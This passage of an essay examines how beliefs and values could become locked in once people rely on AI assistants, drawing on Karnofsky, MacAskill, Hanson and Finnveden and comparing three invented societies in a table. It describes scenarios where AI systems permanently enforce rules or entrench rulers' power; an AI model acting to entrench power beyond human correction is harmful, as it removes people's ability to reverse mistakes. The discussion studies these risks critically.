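Whether lock-in could be undone therefore depends largely on whether competition between powers continues. Karnofsky answers an earlier version of Hanson's criticism in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He thinks technology could remove most sources of change, including ageing, generational turnover and natural disasters, but accepts that competition would be harder to remove. It might still end if the first country to develop advanced AI gained an unbeatable lead, if the major powers divided up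 territory by treaty, or if defence became much easier than attack.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, lists similar conditions: a world government, strong coordination between powers, or a strong defensive advantage. He finds it hard to see how anyone could prevent competition from determining which values survive without at least one of these. If each had a 40% chance of arising when the ones before it didn't, the chance that none would arise is 0.6³, or about 22%.

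Competition would prevent any one ruler from locking in the future, but people might still be unable to change its course. Farming societies displaced hunter-gatherers because they could feed more people on the same land, although hardly anybody would have chosen the worse nutrition and greater disease of early farmers. Karnofsky thinks unrestrained competition could similarly fill the world with beings that do little except work and fight for resources. A campaigner for pigs would have no better prospects in such a world than under a single ruler.

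Nobody has tested a forecast about the next thousand years. Philip Tetlock scored political experts' forecasts for two decades and reported that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. MacAskill's case also relies on claims about history. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, on the philosophy and politics blog Crooked Timber, calls it contentious to say that society is relatively malleable now and that early malleability tends to give way to rigidity.

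MacAskill replies that past change doesn't show that change will continue. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that history must go on as before, but it doesn't show that change is slowing down.

A related argument is that societies have endless chances to enter a permanent state but can never leave one. If the chance of entering one is 1% per century, a society is more likely than not to have done so after about 69 centuries. But people could use that time to make such states harder to enter, and some states that look permanent may not be. The claim that permanent institutions are feasible deserves more weight than any of these dates or percentages, because it rests mainly on how copying, testing and error correction work.

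### From soft to hard lock-in

Epistemic lock-in alone is soft, because people can still campaign against an AI's answer and developers can still change it. It could become hard in two ways.

People could build the prevailing view into lasting institutions even if nobody set out to entrench it. Suppose assistants have called eating pork a personal choice for thirty years when a government drafts an AI-enforced constitution. The drafters ask an assistant which principles are uncontroversial, and they add a clause that farm animals are property without debating it.

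The institution needn't be permanent from the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty more. Their chance of keeping power forever depends on how fast the risk of losing it shrinks. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If it stays at 10% per period, they will eventually lose power, but they have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which together last more than 10,000 years. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent control exists. If so, the opinions that assistants encourage now could matter even though no permanent institution is in sight.

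Epistemic lock-in could also become harder to undo if people lost the ability to notice that a belief was wrong. For example, if the institutes that ran independent diet trials had closed long ago, a few curious people couldn't organise one, even though no law forbade it.

A locked-in false belief about food would probably be easier to escape than an enforced constitution, because food would still affect people's health and somebody could learn to measure the effects again. Vesalius could still check Galen's anatomy by dissecting a corpse, even after people had relied on it for 1,300 years. Measurement couldn't reveal a mistaken value, so people would have to think of the alternative again or find it in an old book.

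The two processes could also strengthen each other. A government that feared drift would have a reason to suppress awkward questions, and this would be much easier if its people had already stopped asking them.

### Would the old exits still work?

People escaped earlier monopolies of knowledge through a change of patron, surviving texts, rival jurisdictions, cheaper media and visible failures. Some of these would work better than others in a society that got most of its answers from AI.

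A change of patron would probably be the fastest way to undo a locked-in belief or value. A new owner or government could correct an assistant's answers for everybody within days, though it could introduce a new error just as quickly. This would no longer be possible if machines enforced the patron's rules and the patron never died.

Surviving texts should be safer than before, since a whole library fits on a disk and the methods that would protect a constitution also protect a banned book. Getting people to read them is harder, and a text that assistants never cite could go as unnoticed as Servetus's account of the lungs did. But an AI asked to search for neglected arguments might find it in an hour.

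A rival jurisdiction would help undo a locked-in belief if people could download its AI model and run it at home, and if that model gave a different answer. If an error appears in everyone's training text, foreign models may repeat it. A world government would remove the option of turning to a rival altogether, because people it harmed couldn't "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute puts it. Rivals also matter because, according to Econlib (2005), a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to the outside world to avoid falling behind, and what they see there can demoralise them.

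Cheaper media helped dissenters reach readers directly. AI makes writing cheaper still, but it also puts an assistant between the writer and the reader, so the lower cost helps unpopular views less. A later invention might bypass assistants. But MacAskill points out that a society could eventually discover everything it can, after which no new medium would arrive.

Visible failure could expose bad dietary advice if someone independent compared people who followed it with people who didn't. It wouldn't expose a mistaken view about pigs' suffering, because a farm that ignores that suffering can stay profitable indefinitely.

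### Conditions for reversal

The table checks three invented societies against five conditions for reversing a belief or value. In the open society, people use a few similar assistants and can vote out their government. In the closed state, the government runs the only legal assistant, but other countries have their own. Under the world constitution, loyal AI systems enforce one set of rules everywhere.

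| Condition | Open society | Closed state | World constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody still records the alternatives | Yes, though few people look | Abroad and in hidden copies | Only if the rules protect archives |
| Independent researchers still gather evidence | Yes, if they keep their funding | Mostly abroad | Only on subjects the rules allow |
| The law permits dissent | Yes | No | Possibly, since dissent is no threat |
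| People can afford to switch | Yes, though schools and companies pay more | Only by risking punishment | No, because there is nothing to switch to |
| People can replace those in control | Yes, through markets, courts and elections | Through a coup, a defeat or a succession | Only if the rules include a way to do it |

The open society meets all five conditions, so it could reverse a mistaken belief. But the conditions don't give anyone a reason to try, so the belief could still last for decades, which is soft lock-in. Citizens of the closed state are in hard lock-in for as long as the regime lasts, but people abroad can preserve what those citizens will need once it ends.

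For values, the last condition matters most. People under the world constitution might be free to keep every book, study pigs and persuade one another that the clause on farm animals is wrong, but the machines would go on enforcing it even if everyone agreed it was wrong.

A constitution could instead allow its own correction. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few chosen ones, such as voting or moral reflection. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson objects that any central power strong enough to protect reflection and limit competition could itself lock in values, and he thinks MacAskill overlooks this danger.

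Entrenching only a few rules would reduce the danger of lock-in but not remove it. A short constitution might guarantee only that anyone may keep any text, run any honest study and vote to replace the enforcers. Machines would still have to decide which studies are honest. The constitution would also have to forbid the government from designing voters' preferences, because otherwise the right to vote would be worthless.
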